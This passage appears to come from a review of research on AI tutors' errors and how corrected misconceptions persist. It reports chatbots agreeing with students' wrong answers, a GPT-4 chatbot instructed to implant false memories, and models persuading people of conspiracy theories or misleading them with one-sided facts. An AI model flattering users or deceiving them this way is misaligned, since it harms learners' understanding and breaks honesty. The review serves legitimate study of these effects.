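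The researchers didn't plant any errors, but the tutor did poorly on this question. The question had several correct options and a "none of these" option, and students often asked about one option at a time, which gave a model that tends to agree with users many chances to approve a wrong one. On average, revising their answers lowered students' scores by 0.10 out of 1, while their confidence in those answers rose by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale.

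Students who saw the reminder lost 0.05 of a mark, and the others lost 0.14. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), so this is only tentative evidence that the reminder helped. Students who saw it also wrote longer messages, averaging 26 words rather than 22. Many students in the course wanted someone else to guarantee the tutor's reliability. One asked for an assurance that any mistakes in their work would be "on [LLM Tutor] and not on me".

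Warning learners that a tutor can make mistakes can also lead them to ask it for more help. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) told some seventh-graders in Tokyo that Maddox, the cartoon fox in their algebra program, could make mistakes, and asked the others only to read Maddox's messages carefully. Among the 252 students, those who were warned asked for more hints (1.09 per step, compared with 0.75), but their error rate didn't change significantly. Maddox's hints were all correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warning helps students catch errors. Class cancellations kept many students from taking the final test, so the paper reports no learning results.

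Li, Song and colleagues (2026), the team behind the statistics experiment, have since compared two changes to the chatbot in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*: shorter replies, and replies that always express uncertainty. Shorter replies helped learners detect errors that involved faulty logic, but didn't lead them to consult other sources more. Constant uncertainty made learners less likely to adopt wrong answers, but had mixed effects on learning. This isn't very surprising, since a chatbot that sounds unsure about everything doesn't help learners tell which answers to doubt. The researchers suggest making the uncertainty signal more credible and finding ways to keep learners working when they turn away from the chatbot.

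### A fallible peer

In *From Intuition to Understanding*, Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025) presented GPT-4o to physics students as a peer rather than a teacher and warned them that it could get up to 40% of questions wrong. This was roughly accurate, as GPT-4o had answered 59% of the questions correctly when tested with written descriptions of the diagrams.

The trial had 165 students, of whom 141 gave usable results. All took a test of common misconceptions about force and motion. Half then discussed the questions they had got wrong with the AI peer, in three exchanges per question. The other half talked to it about the history of physics. Both groups started at about 51%. On a second test straight afterwards, the students who had discussed their mistakes averaged 73.2%, compared with 62.7% for the control group.

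Six physics graduate students then graded all 822 conversations about the mistakes. Nearly 20% contained at least one definitely false statement, and in 11% the AI explained the key concept inaccurately. In 6% of the conversations, the student accepted the explanation and appeared to learn the concept wrongly. If these all came from the 11% with a faulty explanation of the key concept, students accepted the faulty explanation and appeared to learn from it about half the time. These students therefore seem more careful than Li's, but the graders had to infer what students understood from transcripts, which is a rough measure of uptake.

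On the later test, students did about equally well on a concept whether the AI had explained it clearly or wrongly. Weijers and colleagues suggest that the discussion mattered more than the explanation. A simpler explanation is that their instructions gave the AI the correct answer to each question, so a student could hear a muddled account of Newton's third law and still learn which option was right. The result therefore can't be assumed to hold for a tutor that works from a wrong answer.

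The trial also can't show that calling the AI a fallible peer helped, because every student received that description, including the control group. The trial compared discussing one's mistakes with discussing something else. Testing the label's effect would require another group that had the same discussions with an AI presented as an expert.

### False memories after a chatbot interview

None of the experiments described so far retested learners after a delay. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues did so in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), though they studied witnesses rather than students. They showed 200 people a two-and-a-half-minute silent video of an armed robbery. Most participants then answered 25 questions about it, five of which contained a false detail. One of the five asked about a security camera where the robbers had dropped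 off their car, although they had arrived on foot.

Some participants answered these questions in a written survey and others with a scripted chatbot. A third group talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to confirm the false details. When a participant agreed that there was a camera, this chatbot praised the answer and added that the camera had probably recorded the car. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then took a memory test, and 194 of the 200 took it again a week later. The table shows how many of the five false details people remembered as real.

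| What participants did after the video | False details remembered the same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The GPT-4 group's false memories do not seem to have faded after a week, but the control group's nearly doubled, so the gap between the groups shrank from 25.6 points to 16.4. More than a third of the chatbot's apparent effect was gone, and a researcher who retested only the people who had talked to the chatbot would have missed this. Retesting only tutored students would have the same problem, because a false belief can become more or less common among untutored students between the lesson and the delayed test.

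After a week, people in the GPT-4 group also remained more confident in their false memories than people in the control group. As in the statistics experiment, people with less experience of chatbots were more susceptible, but so were people who reported more familiarity with AI technology in general.

These percentages are hard to apply to tutoring. A witness sees the robbery once and can't check the video, while a student will probably encounter the meaning of a p-value again in a textbook or lecture. That should make a tutor's error easier to correct. But a student may also use a false rule in dozens of problems, and each use could strengthen their belief in it. A week is also much shorter than the months between a lesson and a final exam.

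In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary of it, some discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and the rest did neither. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot led to significantly more. If this holds for lessons, the same error could do more damage in a conversation with a tutor than in a textbook. However, the chatbot was designed to slip in false information, while a tutor that makes an honest mistake may mention it only once.

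### Persuasion and correction

The largest experiments on chatbots and false beliefs concern conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then talked to a chatbot that argued for or against it.

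With its safeguards removed, GPT-4o raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. Participants didn't seem to think less of the chatbot for making false arguments. They rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that debunked it. In the first study, promoting the theory also raised trust in AI more than debunking it did.

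These chatbots were allowed to invent evidence and told to persist, so we can infer little about an ordinary tutor's mistakes from the size of the effect. The participants' reactions are more relevant because, like Li's learners, they had little way to check a fluent chatbot's claims during the conversation. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more readily in both directions, while frequent users were harder to persuade.

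Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced the rise in belief to 4.6 points. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which it ended up arguing against the theory. In other conversations, it still misled people by choosing true facts and leaving out their context. A tutor that gives one-sided answers can accidentally mislead learners in the same way.

The researchers also tested four newer models that were allowed to lie. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and lowered belief by 14 points. But a model that doesn't follow an instruction to mislead may still give in to a student, as GPT-5.2 sometimes did in Kasneci and Kasneci's benchmark.

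The most encouraging result came from a correction at the end of each session. Participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory read a notice that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the transcript of the first conversation and rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

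Few misled students will get a correction like this one, which came within minutes from a system with access to exactly what the person had heard. A tutor's error may go unnoticed for months. As a condition of deceiving participants, Costello and colleagues corrected everyone who had heard the case for a theory before letting them leave, so there was no uncorrected group to follow. They also didn't measure belief again after that day, and the correction's effect may have worn off later.

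## Why corrected errors come back

Costello and colleagues corrected their participants within minutes, while the false claims were still fresh. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how well corrections work, mostly with invented news stories, trivia questions and popular myths rather than lessons. They describe two problems. In the continued influence effect, people go on reasoning from an error after learning that it is false, even if they remember the correction. In belief regression, a correction works on the day, but belief later drifts back towards where it started.

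### The warehouse fire

The best-known experiments on continued influence use a made-up fire. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, gave 61 students a booklet of 13 short messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth message said that a closet near a short circuit contained oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. For some students, the eleventh message corrected this, saying the closet had been empty. After writing down what they remembered and spending ten minutes on another task, the students answered questions about the fire. Some questions asked for facts in the messages, while others required an inference, such as what could have caused the explosions.

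Students who had read the correction gave an average of 3.40 answers that fitted the paint and gas, not significantly fewer than the 3.88 given by students who never saw a correction. Yet 80% of the corrected students could recall the correction, so most of them hadn't missed it.

A third group read that the closet was empty from the start, and that a store across the street sold oil paint and gas cylinders. Four in five of these students remembered what the store sold, but on average they gave only 1.13 answers that fitted paint and gas. Hearing about paint and gas didn't affect students' reasoning unless the idea explained something.

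The question's wording also made a big difference. When Johnson and Seifert asked outright what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of all the students blamed the paint and gas. A researcher who asked only that question would have concluded that the false message had little effect. Similarly, a student might recite the correct definition of a p-value and still read a p-value of 0.03 as a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true.

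In a second experiment, with 81 students, Johnson and Seifert tested whether replacing the false explanation helps. Some students learned only that the closet was empty, and others also read about gasoline-soaked rags, which suggested arson.

| What students read | Answers that fitted paint and gas | Answers that fitted arson |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, with no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 1.33 |
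| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" and the rags | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| Only the rags | 2.10 | 4.33 |

The denial alone had almost no effect, while the denial that named another cause brought students close to the level of those who had never heard of the paint. But these students still mentioned the paint and gas directly about as often as the other misinformed groups did.

Later results are more favorable to corrections that offer no alternative explanation. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, ran the same story online with 78 Americans. A plain correction significantly reduced references to the paint and gas. It is unclear whether adding the arson explanation helped further, because the two groups had only 21 and 25 people. They write that, across the literature, people who read a correction usually rely on the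 error less than people who don't, but more than people who never saw the error.

### Why a remembered correction may not help

Psychologists have two main explanations for continued influence. According to the retrieval-failure account, people remember both the error and the correction. The error comes to mind automatically, but recalling the correction takes effort and sometimes fails. According to the model-updating account, people build a mental model of what happened and why, and they fail to revise it properly when part of it turns out to be false. If the paint didn't fuel the fire, the explosions have no cause. People keep the old explanation because an incomplete one is hard to use.

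The second warehouse experiment fits the model-updating account better. Of the students who read only the denial, 95% recalled it, compared with 75% of those who also read about the rags. Yet the students who read only the denial relied on the error more, which is hard to explain if forgetting the correction is the main problem.

Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) ran a more direct test in *The continued influence effect and situation models*. They had 435 people read a report about a waterworks that shut down, supposedly because a company had dumped toxic chemicals. The report later retracted the accusation. Each statement came from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger, and some participants learned the source before reading the statement and others afterwards.

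Learning about the source affected the error's continued influence only when participants learned about it in advance. In that case, a credible accuser increased the error's influence and a credible retraction reduced it. Participants' understanding of the event, which the researchers measured with questions during the report, explained all or part of these effects. If continued influence arose when people search their memory for an answer, learning about the source late should also have mattered, because they would know whom to trust by the time they searched. Hey and colleagues conclude that retrieval failure can't fully explain continued influence, though they also found some effects that model updating alone doesn't explain.

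Both accounts could be true of the same student. A student who thinks a p-value is the probability of the null hypothesis has a simple explanation for why small p-values count against that hypothesis. If the tutor says only that the definition is wrong, the student loses that explanation without getting another. Even if the tutor supplies a better one, the student could forget it by spring.

In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), people who received a detailed warning about the effect beforehand relied less on outdated information, but still relied on it to some extent.

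### Forgetting which claims were false

The fire experiments tested people in one sitting, so they can't show whether corrections wear off. In *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022) followed 612 Americans for a month. Participants rated 16 myths and 16 facts from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true). Two-thirds then read a short explanation of each item, which labeled it true or false and cited a reputable source. Everyone rated the items again straight away and a month later. Those who had read the explanations also said whether they remembered the researchers calling each item true or false.

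Participants believed the myths (a rating of 6 or more) in 11.7% of cases immediately after the corrections and in 27.4% a month later. The table divides these cases by what people remembered. The bottom row is the total minus the other two groups.

| What participants remembered about a myth they believed | Share of all myth ratings, same day | Share a month later |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers said it was false | 7.0% | 6.2% |
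| The researchers said it was true | 4.1% | 15.6% |
| Unsure | 0.6% | 5.6% |

On the first day, most people who still believed a myth after it was corrected remembered the correction but didn't accept it. The share of people who did this had barely changed a month later. Nearly all the growth in belief came from people who had forgotten what the correction said, and many of them now thought the researchers had said the myth was true. Among those who believed a myth after a month, 78% had correctly labeled it false on the first day.

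To measure how much of a correction wears off, Swire-Thompson and colleagues divide the rebound in belief by the original drop:

belief regression = (rating after a month − rating just after the correction) ÷ (rating before the correction − rating just after it)

Suppose a student rates their belief in a myth at 8 before a correction, 2 after it and 5 a month later. The 3-point rebound is half of the 6-point drop, so the index is 0.5 and half of the correction's effect has gone. An index of 1 means belief has returned to its original level. About 78% of participants had an index between 0 and 1, so most kept part of the benefit.

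Memory for the correction accounted for 66% of the differences between people on this index, after an adjustment for measurement error. This is a correlation, and people's beliefs could partly have shaped their answers to the memory questions. Someone who believes a myth and can't remember what the researchers said about it may guess that the researchers called it true. The order of the memory and belief questions made no difference to the ratings, but that doesn't rule out such guesses.

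The two accounts of continued influence may both be right, but at different times. Failure to update the mental model seems to matter most soon after the correction, while forgetting seems to matter more as the weeks pass. This is an inference from separate studies, since no single experiment has tested both explanations over months.

### Why a familiar claim seems true

Corrected errors can come back because a claim can still feel familiar after people forget details such as who made it and whether it was true, and that familiarity makes it more believable. Connor Desai and Reimers summarize the research on this *illusory truth effect*, which shows that people process repeated statements more easily than new ones and judge them to be truer.

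Since a correction usually has to repeat the error, this predicts that correcting an error could strengthen belief in it. Peter and Koch (2016), in *When Debunking Scientific Myths Fails (and When It Does Not)*, found that correcting a myth could make people more likely to misremember it as true, after a few minutes and even more so after five days. But this doesn't seem to be the usual result. Every correction in Swire-Thompson's study began by repeating the myth, and a month later only about 10% of participants believed the myths more than they had at the start. Connor Desai and Reimers also cite evidence that corrections work better when they repeat the error.

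Repetition before the correction is a bigger worry. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, pooled 32 studies and found that corrections worked less well if people had heard the error several times, if it came from a credible source, or if the correction was delayed. All three could easily apply to a tutor's mistake. A student who trusts the tutor might see the same wrong definition in October, November and December, and not learn that it is wrong until after the January exam.

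### Confident errors return

In *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*, Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011) asked students general-knowledge questions about science. The students rated their confidence in each answer and then saw the correct one. Half the students answered the questions again immediately, and the other half did so a week later.

Students who answered again after a week corrected fewer of their errors than those who answered again immediately, and they sometimes repeated their original wrong answer. Testing the effect of the feedback only on the first day would not have shown this.

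Students were more likely to correct errors they had made with high confidence. This *hypercorrection effect* is surprising, since one might expect firm beliefs to be the hardest to shift. A likely reason is that people pay more attention when they are sure of an answer and turn out to be wrong. In Swire-Thompson's data, people who were more surprised by the corrections relapsed slightly less, which weakly supports this explanation.

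Students were more likely to correct a confident error than an unconfident one. But if they had forgotten the correct answer a week later, they were also more likely to repeat a confident error.

A theory that Robert and Elizabeth Bjork proposed in 1992 can explain both results. They distinguish *storage strength*, which is how well someone has learned something, from *retrieval strength*, which is how easily it comes to mind now. A phone number you used for ten years as a child has high storage strength, even if you can't recall it today. The number of the hotel room you're staying in this week has high retrieval strength, but it will have very little next month. In the theory, retrieval strength fades faster for things with low storage strength.

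Suppose a student is sure that Mercury is the hottest planet, when in fact it is Venus.

1. Before the feedback, "Mercury" has high storage strength, because the student has believed it for years, and high retrieval strength, because it comes to mind at once.
2. The feedback is a surprise, so the student pays attention. "Venus" now has high retrieval strength, but its storage strength is still low after one encounter.
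3. On an immediate retest, "Venus" comes to mind easily and the student gives the correct answer.
4. Over the next week, the retrieval strength of "Venus" falls quickly. That of "Mercury" falls slowly.
5. If the student can still recall "Venus", the surprise has done its job. If not, "Mercury" is waiting as the obvious answer.

Suppose another student only guessed "Mars". The correct answer surprised this student less, so they are more likely to forget it. But "Mars" also has little storage strength, so they will probably make a new guess or leave the question blank. Both students score zero on the question, but only the first still has the original belief.

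This explanation fits the results well, but no one can observe storage strength directly. It is inferred from the answers and confidence that Butler, Fazio and Marsh measured. Their participants also saw the correct answer only once. A student who sees it again in lectures and homework should be less likely to forget it.

The theory makes different predictions about reinforced and seeded misconceptions. Learners have often believed a reinforced misconception for years, so it should have high storage strength and be likely to return. A seeded misconception is new, so if the learner hears it once and is corrected the next day, the misconception and the correction should start out closer in storage strength. But if the learner uses it in 40 homework problems before the correction, it may be as hard to displace as an older belief.

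### How much corrections help on average

A correction can help without fully undoing an error. Suppose students rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly they believe that a p-value is the probability of the null hypothesis. Those who never heard this claim from a tutor average 30, those who heard it without a correction average 60, and those who heard it and then a correction average 40. The correction lowered belief by 20 points, which is the *correction effect*. Corrected students still average 10 points higher than those who never heard the claim from a tutor, which is the *persistence effect*.

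Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, usually express the gap between two groups in standard deviations, written as *d*. If *d* is 0.4, the average person in the higher-scoring group scores above about 66% of the other group. Sally Chan, Jones and colleagues' *Debunking* (2017) reported very large correction effects, between 1.14 and 1.33. It also found large persistence effects, according to the review *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*.

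Walter and Tukachinsky agree that corrections don't fully remove the effect of misinformation, but they found much less of it left over. Across 6,527 participants, they estimated a correlation of −0.05, where 0 means no remaining effect and −1 or 1 means a perfect relationship. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The two meta-analyses, published three years apart, disagree about whether the remaining effect is large or tiny. This is probably largely because they included different experiments, so neither estimate is a good forecast for an AI tutor.

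### The dispute over science misinformation

Chan and Albarracín's *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (2023) intensified the argument. It pooled 205 results from 60,861 people and concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. After the researchers corrected some coding mistakes, the average effect was d = 0.11 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26). If that meant that corrections don't work, misled students would be hard to help.

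The average doesn't mean that corrections have no effect. Lucy Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, object that it combined correction effects with persistence effects, after giving the persistence effects a minus sign. In the p-value example, a correction effect of 20 points and a persistence effect of 10 would be reported as a correction effect of 5. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost would suggest that the diet had no effect, even though the dieter lost weight.

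When Simmons separated the correction effect from the persistence effect, the averages were 0.48 and −0.39, both statistically significant. He warns readers not to quote either average as a fact about corrections, since the studies differ so much. But the averages have opposite signs, which explains why the combined figure was close to zero.

Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend the combined measure in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. They use "debunk" to mean defeating a claim, not just weakening it, so a score of zero means that as much misinformation persisted as the correction removed. They also had a practical reason to combine the two effects, since only 28% of the experiments measured both. Finally, the combined results looked more balanced than the separate ones, which seemed biased in opposite directions. Researchers who study corrections seemed to leave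 ineffective ones unpublished, while those who study persistence seemed to leave out cases where little misinformation persisted.

This last point is a good reason to distrust the separate averages, but it gives little reason to trust the combined one, because two biases in opposite directions can make the results look balanced without canceling exactly. The reply also reports an effect of corrections, at d = 0.39 (0.28 to 0.50), far below the 1.14 to 1.33 of the 2017 analysis.

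The two sides mostly dispute what the average means, but they also disagree about how other researchers have read the paper. Of 52 papers that cited it, Butler and colleagues counted 18 that used it as evidence that science corrections do little or nothing, while Chan and Albarracín counted six. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025) reran the analysis in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)* and reproduced the main results, although some of their further checks came out differently.

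The correction effect shows whether it is worth telling a misled student about the error, and the persistence effect shows how much of the false belief will remain afterwards. On current evidence, corrections for science misinformation reduce false beliefs but do not fully remove them. The American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* reaches the same conclusion and adds that corrections work best when they explain in detail why the claim is wrong.

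### Fading within two weeks

These averages don't show how long a correction lasts. In *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, Chae, Groeling and Song (2026) ran two experiments with 6,983 participants in all, questioning the same people repeatedly after a fact-check. People updated their beliefs at once, but the effect had largely faded within two weeks. According to *Extend the power of a fact check with accuracy prompts*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the decline starts after about five to seven days.

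In the second experiment, some participants received short reminders to think about whether the claims were accurate. The reminders didn't repeat the whole fact-check, but they helped people retain the correction for up to two weeks. *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), a summary from Song's research group, suggests this is because people don't necessarily forget the truth, but it comes to mind less readily. This differs from Swire-Thompson's result, where many people misremembered the correction itself. Both could happen, and a test could tell them apart by checking whether a small hint brings back the correct answer.

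Not every correction fades within two weeks. In *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation*, researchers corrected myths about cancer and tested belief in them two weeks later. The "truth sandwich", which puts the false claim between two statements of the truth, did no better than an ordinary refutation, but both formats were highly effective.

### How long researchers have waited

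| Experiment | What people had to unlearn | Longest delay | Result at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Seifert | A false cause in a news story | Minutes | A bare denial had little effect |
| Peter and Koch | Science myths | 5 days | More people misremembered corrected myths as true |
| Butler, Fazio and Marsh | Their own wrong answers | 1 week | Fewer errors corrected than on an immediate test |
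| Chae, Groeling and Song | False claims in a fact-check | 2 weeks | Most of the effect had gone |
| *The truth sandwich format* | Cancer myths | 2 weeks | Corrections still highly effective |
| Swire-Thompson and colleagues | Popular myths | 1 month | Belief in myths up from 11.7% to 27.4% |

A month is a long follow-up in this field. Swire-Thompson and colleagues write that the vast majority of studies measure belief only immediately after the correction. A student who learns something false in October and takes the exam in May has seven months to forget the correction, and few experiments follow people for nearly that long.

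Forgetting usually slows down with time, so most of the rise in belief after a correction could happen in the first few weeks, and we shouldn't assume that it continues at the same rate. Swire-Thompson and colleagues measured belief at only two points after the correction, and they note that a third would have let them estimate the shape of the curve. School misconceptions can last for years, but students often hold those before the lesson, and everyday experience keeps supporting some of them.

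### Are one-off errors simply forgotten?

Perhaps none of this matters for most tutor errors. People forget most of what they read only once, probably including a chatbot's false statements. A student who forgets both the error and its correction won't go back to believing the error.

Some of the evidence supports this view. Swire-Thompson and colleagues compared corrected myths with confirmed facts, because earlier research suggested that people relapse more on myths. Much of that difference came from the choice of items. The facts were already more believable than the myths were unbelievable, so belief in the facts had less room to change. For eight myths and eight facts matched for this, the index was 0.49 for myths and 0.37 for facts. That difference was not significant, though another analysis of the same items found a very small significant difference. So a correction seems to fade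 much as any other new information does. A remembered detail can also have little effect on reasoning, as it did for the people who read about paint in the store across the street.

The panel experiments had similar results. Chae, Groeling and Song found no lasting "belief echoes", which are traces of a false claim that remain after a successful correction.

In most of the relapses in these studies, people also returned to a belief they had held beforehand. Swire-Thompson's participants started with opinions about the myths, and Butler, Fazio and Marsh's students supplied their own wrong answers. A learner with a seeded misconception had no such belief to go back to, so these results are better evidence about reinforced misconceptions than about seeded ones.

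But a single conversation can have a lasting effect. In the experiment with witnesses to a robbery, people who had talked to the misleading GPT-4 chatbot held about as many false memories a week later as on the first day, and still more than the control group. And many tutor errors aren't isolated details like the paint across the street. A student who learns a false definition of a p-value can use it to explain why small values matter and to answer a whole class of exercises, and each use strengthens the false belief. A wrong date that nobody needs again will probably fade, but it's much less safe to assume that a wrong rule learned at the start of a semester will.

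## How long misconceptions last in school subjects

A wrong date leads a learner to answer one question wrongly, while a false concept can affect many answers, including those to questions the learner has never seen, because it supports other beliefs and the learner reasons from it. *Two Kinds and Four Sub-Types of Misconceived Knowledge, Ways to Change It* (Chi, 2013) illustrates the difference with blood. Some students believe that all blood vessels have valves, although arteries don't. A teacher can correct this without changing much else. But about half of the participants in Chi's studies misunderstood the whole system. They thought that blood picks up oxygen in the heart, travels round the body and comes back, when it actually makes two loops, one to the lungs for oxygen and another to the rest of the body.

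A student who pictures circulation as a single loop will be wrong about where blood goes when it leaves the heart and what the lungs are for, and these wrong answers will be consistent with each other. The student can also keep this picture after a correct lesson. For example, the student may read that the right side of the heart pumps blood to the lungs, which is true, but assume that the blood delivers oxygen there, as it does in the rest of the body.

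Such pictures can change. Five of eight students who started with the single-loop model reached the correct one after reading a text about circulation and explaining it to themselves. Other students keep their misconceptions through years of school, and researchers disagree about why.

### What misconceptions are made of

The main theories make different predictions about an error that a tutor introduces. These predictions are inferences, because nobody devised the theories with AI tutors in mind.

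*The Development of Students' Understanding of Science* (Vosniadou, 2019) argues that young children organize their everyday experience into *framework theories*, which are loose but fairly coherent sets of beliefs about how the world works. When a scientific explanation conflicts with the framework, children interpret it through their existing beliefs and often end up with a hybrid of the two. For example, a child may say that night falls because the sun goes behind the mountains and also because the earth moves.

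If this is right, a tutor's error should last when it fits the learner's framework. When it doesn't, the learner may ignore it or blend it with older ideas into a belief the tutor never stated. Correct explanations can also have this effect. Vosniadou and Skopeliti gave elementary school students a text with the scientific explanation of day and night, and many who began with an intuitive explanation either ignored the text or formed a new misconception. So a misconception that appears after a lesson doesn't prove that the tutor said anything false.

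Chi puts more weight on categories. A student who thinks the heart adds oxygen to blood has the wrong organ but is right that an organ does this, so telling them it's the lungs usually helps. A student who thinks a thrown ball contains a force that keeps it moving has made a deeper mistake, because force isn't the kind of thing an object can contain. Telling this student that the ball contains no force, or a different force, doesn't correct the category mistake.

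On Chi's account, a tutor's mistake is easy to correct if it named the wrong organ, but a one-line correction may not be enough if it said that a drink gets cold because coldness flows out of the ice. The false definition of a p-value could be either kind of mistake. The student is right that a p-value is a probability and wrong about what it is the probability of, which resembles naming the wrong organ. But a student who has never distinguished the probability of the data from the probability of the hypothesis may need more than a corrected definition.

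diSessa, one of the authors of *Misconceptions Reconceived*, doubts that students have anything as organized as a theory. In his account, intuitive physics consists of many small pieces drawn from experience, such as the idea that more effort produces more effect. He calls them *p-prims* (the "p" has nothing to do with p-values). Different situations bring different pieces to mind, which would explain why students often give inconsistent explanations of the same phenomenon in different settings. A planted error should then come out mainly in situations that resemble the original lesson. A delayed test with only one question on the topic could miss the error, or make it look more general than it is.

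Vosniadou, who defends a rival theory, objects that loose fragments can't explain the more complex misconceptions that resist teaching. But she accepts that p-prims may exist within a framework, and Özdemir and Clark (2007) warn against caricaturing either side. Researchers who favor fragments don't think the fragments combine at random, and those who favor theories don't think children test hypotheses like scientists. It seems quite possible that some misconceptions fit one account and others fit the other.

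### Old ideas beneath correct answers

Learning the correct idea doesn't seem to erase the old one. The best-known evidence is a 2012 experiment by Shtulman and Valcarcel, described in Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think*. They asked 150 college students to judge 200 scientific statements true or false as quickly as possible. Intuition and science agree on half the statements, such as "the moon revolves around the Earth", and conflict on the rest, such as "the Earth revolves around the sun". Students took almost half a second longer, on average, to judge the statements on which intuition and science conflict. Shtulman and Harrington (2016) report in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan* that 86% of the 50 concepts covered by the statements showed signs of conflict.

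*Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011) describes an earlier version with 65 students that covered the same kinds of topics. The table shows five of the ten topics.

| Topic | Correct when intuition and science agree | Correct when they conflict | Extra time when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 0.60 s |
| Matter | 90% | 61% | 0.40 s |
| Astronomy | 83% | 66% | 0.24 s |
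| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 0.17 s |
| Mechanics | 78% | 50% | 0.15 s |

Random guessing would have produced a score of 50%, so many students had probably never learned the science of evolution and mechanics, and their wrong answers reflect an old idea that was never replaced. Slow correct answers are better evidence that old and new ideas coexist. When Shtulman and Valcarcel looked only at correct answers, students were still significantly slower on conflicting statements in nine of the ten topics.

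The delay doesn't go away with age. Shtulman and Harrington gave the task to 104 students and to 48 adults with an average age of 65. The delay averaged 0.36 seconds for the students and 0.69 seconds for the older adults. General slowing may explain part of this difference, since the older adults took about 50% longer per statement overall. Ten of the older adults were science professors, who were more accurate than the rest but still had a delay of 0.46 seconds.

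In the 2012 experiment, the students with the highest accuracy were especially slow on the conflicting statements. This is evidence against the idea that people recall counterintuitive ideas more slowly only because they learn them less well, since better learning should have made these students faster. Potvin (2017), in *The coexistence claim and its possible implications for success in teaching*, also argues for coexistence, using brain imaging as well as response times.

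Teaching seems to make students more likely to choose the scientific idea over the intuitive one. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, gave 138 students a seven-minute tutorial on either living things or matter. It explained the science and refuted common misconceptions. In the topic they had studied, the gap in accuracy between intuitive and counterintuitive statements fell from 10 percentage points to 4. The tutorial had no detectable effect on the extra time students took to judge counterintuitive statements, which shrank just as much in the topic they hadn't studied.

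In a separate experiment with 100 students, showing scientific pictures between the statements made answers slightly more accurate than showing everyday photographs or no pictures. This suggests that a student could do better in an exam full of diagrams than in conversation at home. All these experiments tested people in a single session, so they don't show whether students who answer correctly but slowly are more likely to get the same question wrong months later.

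### Following students for months and years

Follow-ups of ordinary teaching are more encouraging, at least about correct ideas. Novak and Musonda's twelve-year study, among the longest, followed the effects of an early science program. Novak explains in *Results and Implications of a 12-Year Longitudinal Study of Science Concept Learning* (2005) that they wanted to challenge the prevailing view of how limited young children's thinking was. The study is an imperfect guide to tutor errors, because later lessons would tend to support what the program taught but would be more likely to contradict a tutor's error.

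In physics, *Do they stay fixed?* (Francis, Adams and Noonan, 1998) followed three introductory classes for non-physics majors. The classes used inquiry-based tutorials, and students' gains on a test of force and motion lasted for up to four years. These gains are in total scores, so they don't show what happened to particular misconceptions.

*Retention of conceptual learning after an interactive introductory physics course* (Wilcox, Pollock and Bolton, 2020) reports on students at the University of Colorado Boulder who took a 47-question test on force and motion at the end of their first physics course and again at the start of the second. The 1,068 students with both scores took the tests one to 15 months apart. On average they got 0.87 more questions right the second time, possibly because they had studied for the final exam, which came a week after the first test. Longer gaps were associated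 with slightly worse changes in score, but the correlation was only −0.1.

The average was stable, but many individual answers changed. On a typical question, 82.4% of students were right both times or wrong both times. The other 17.6% switched, or about eight questions per student. Given the small rise in the average, roughly four and a half of these went from wrong to right and a little under four from right to wrong. Some of the changes to wrong answers may be misconceptions coming back, and others may be slips or lucky guesses that didn't repeat. The analysis records only right and wrong, so it can't distinguish these causes or show whether a student who was wrong twice chose the same wrong answer.

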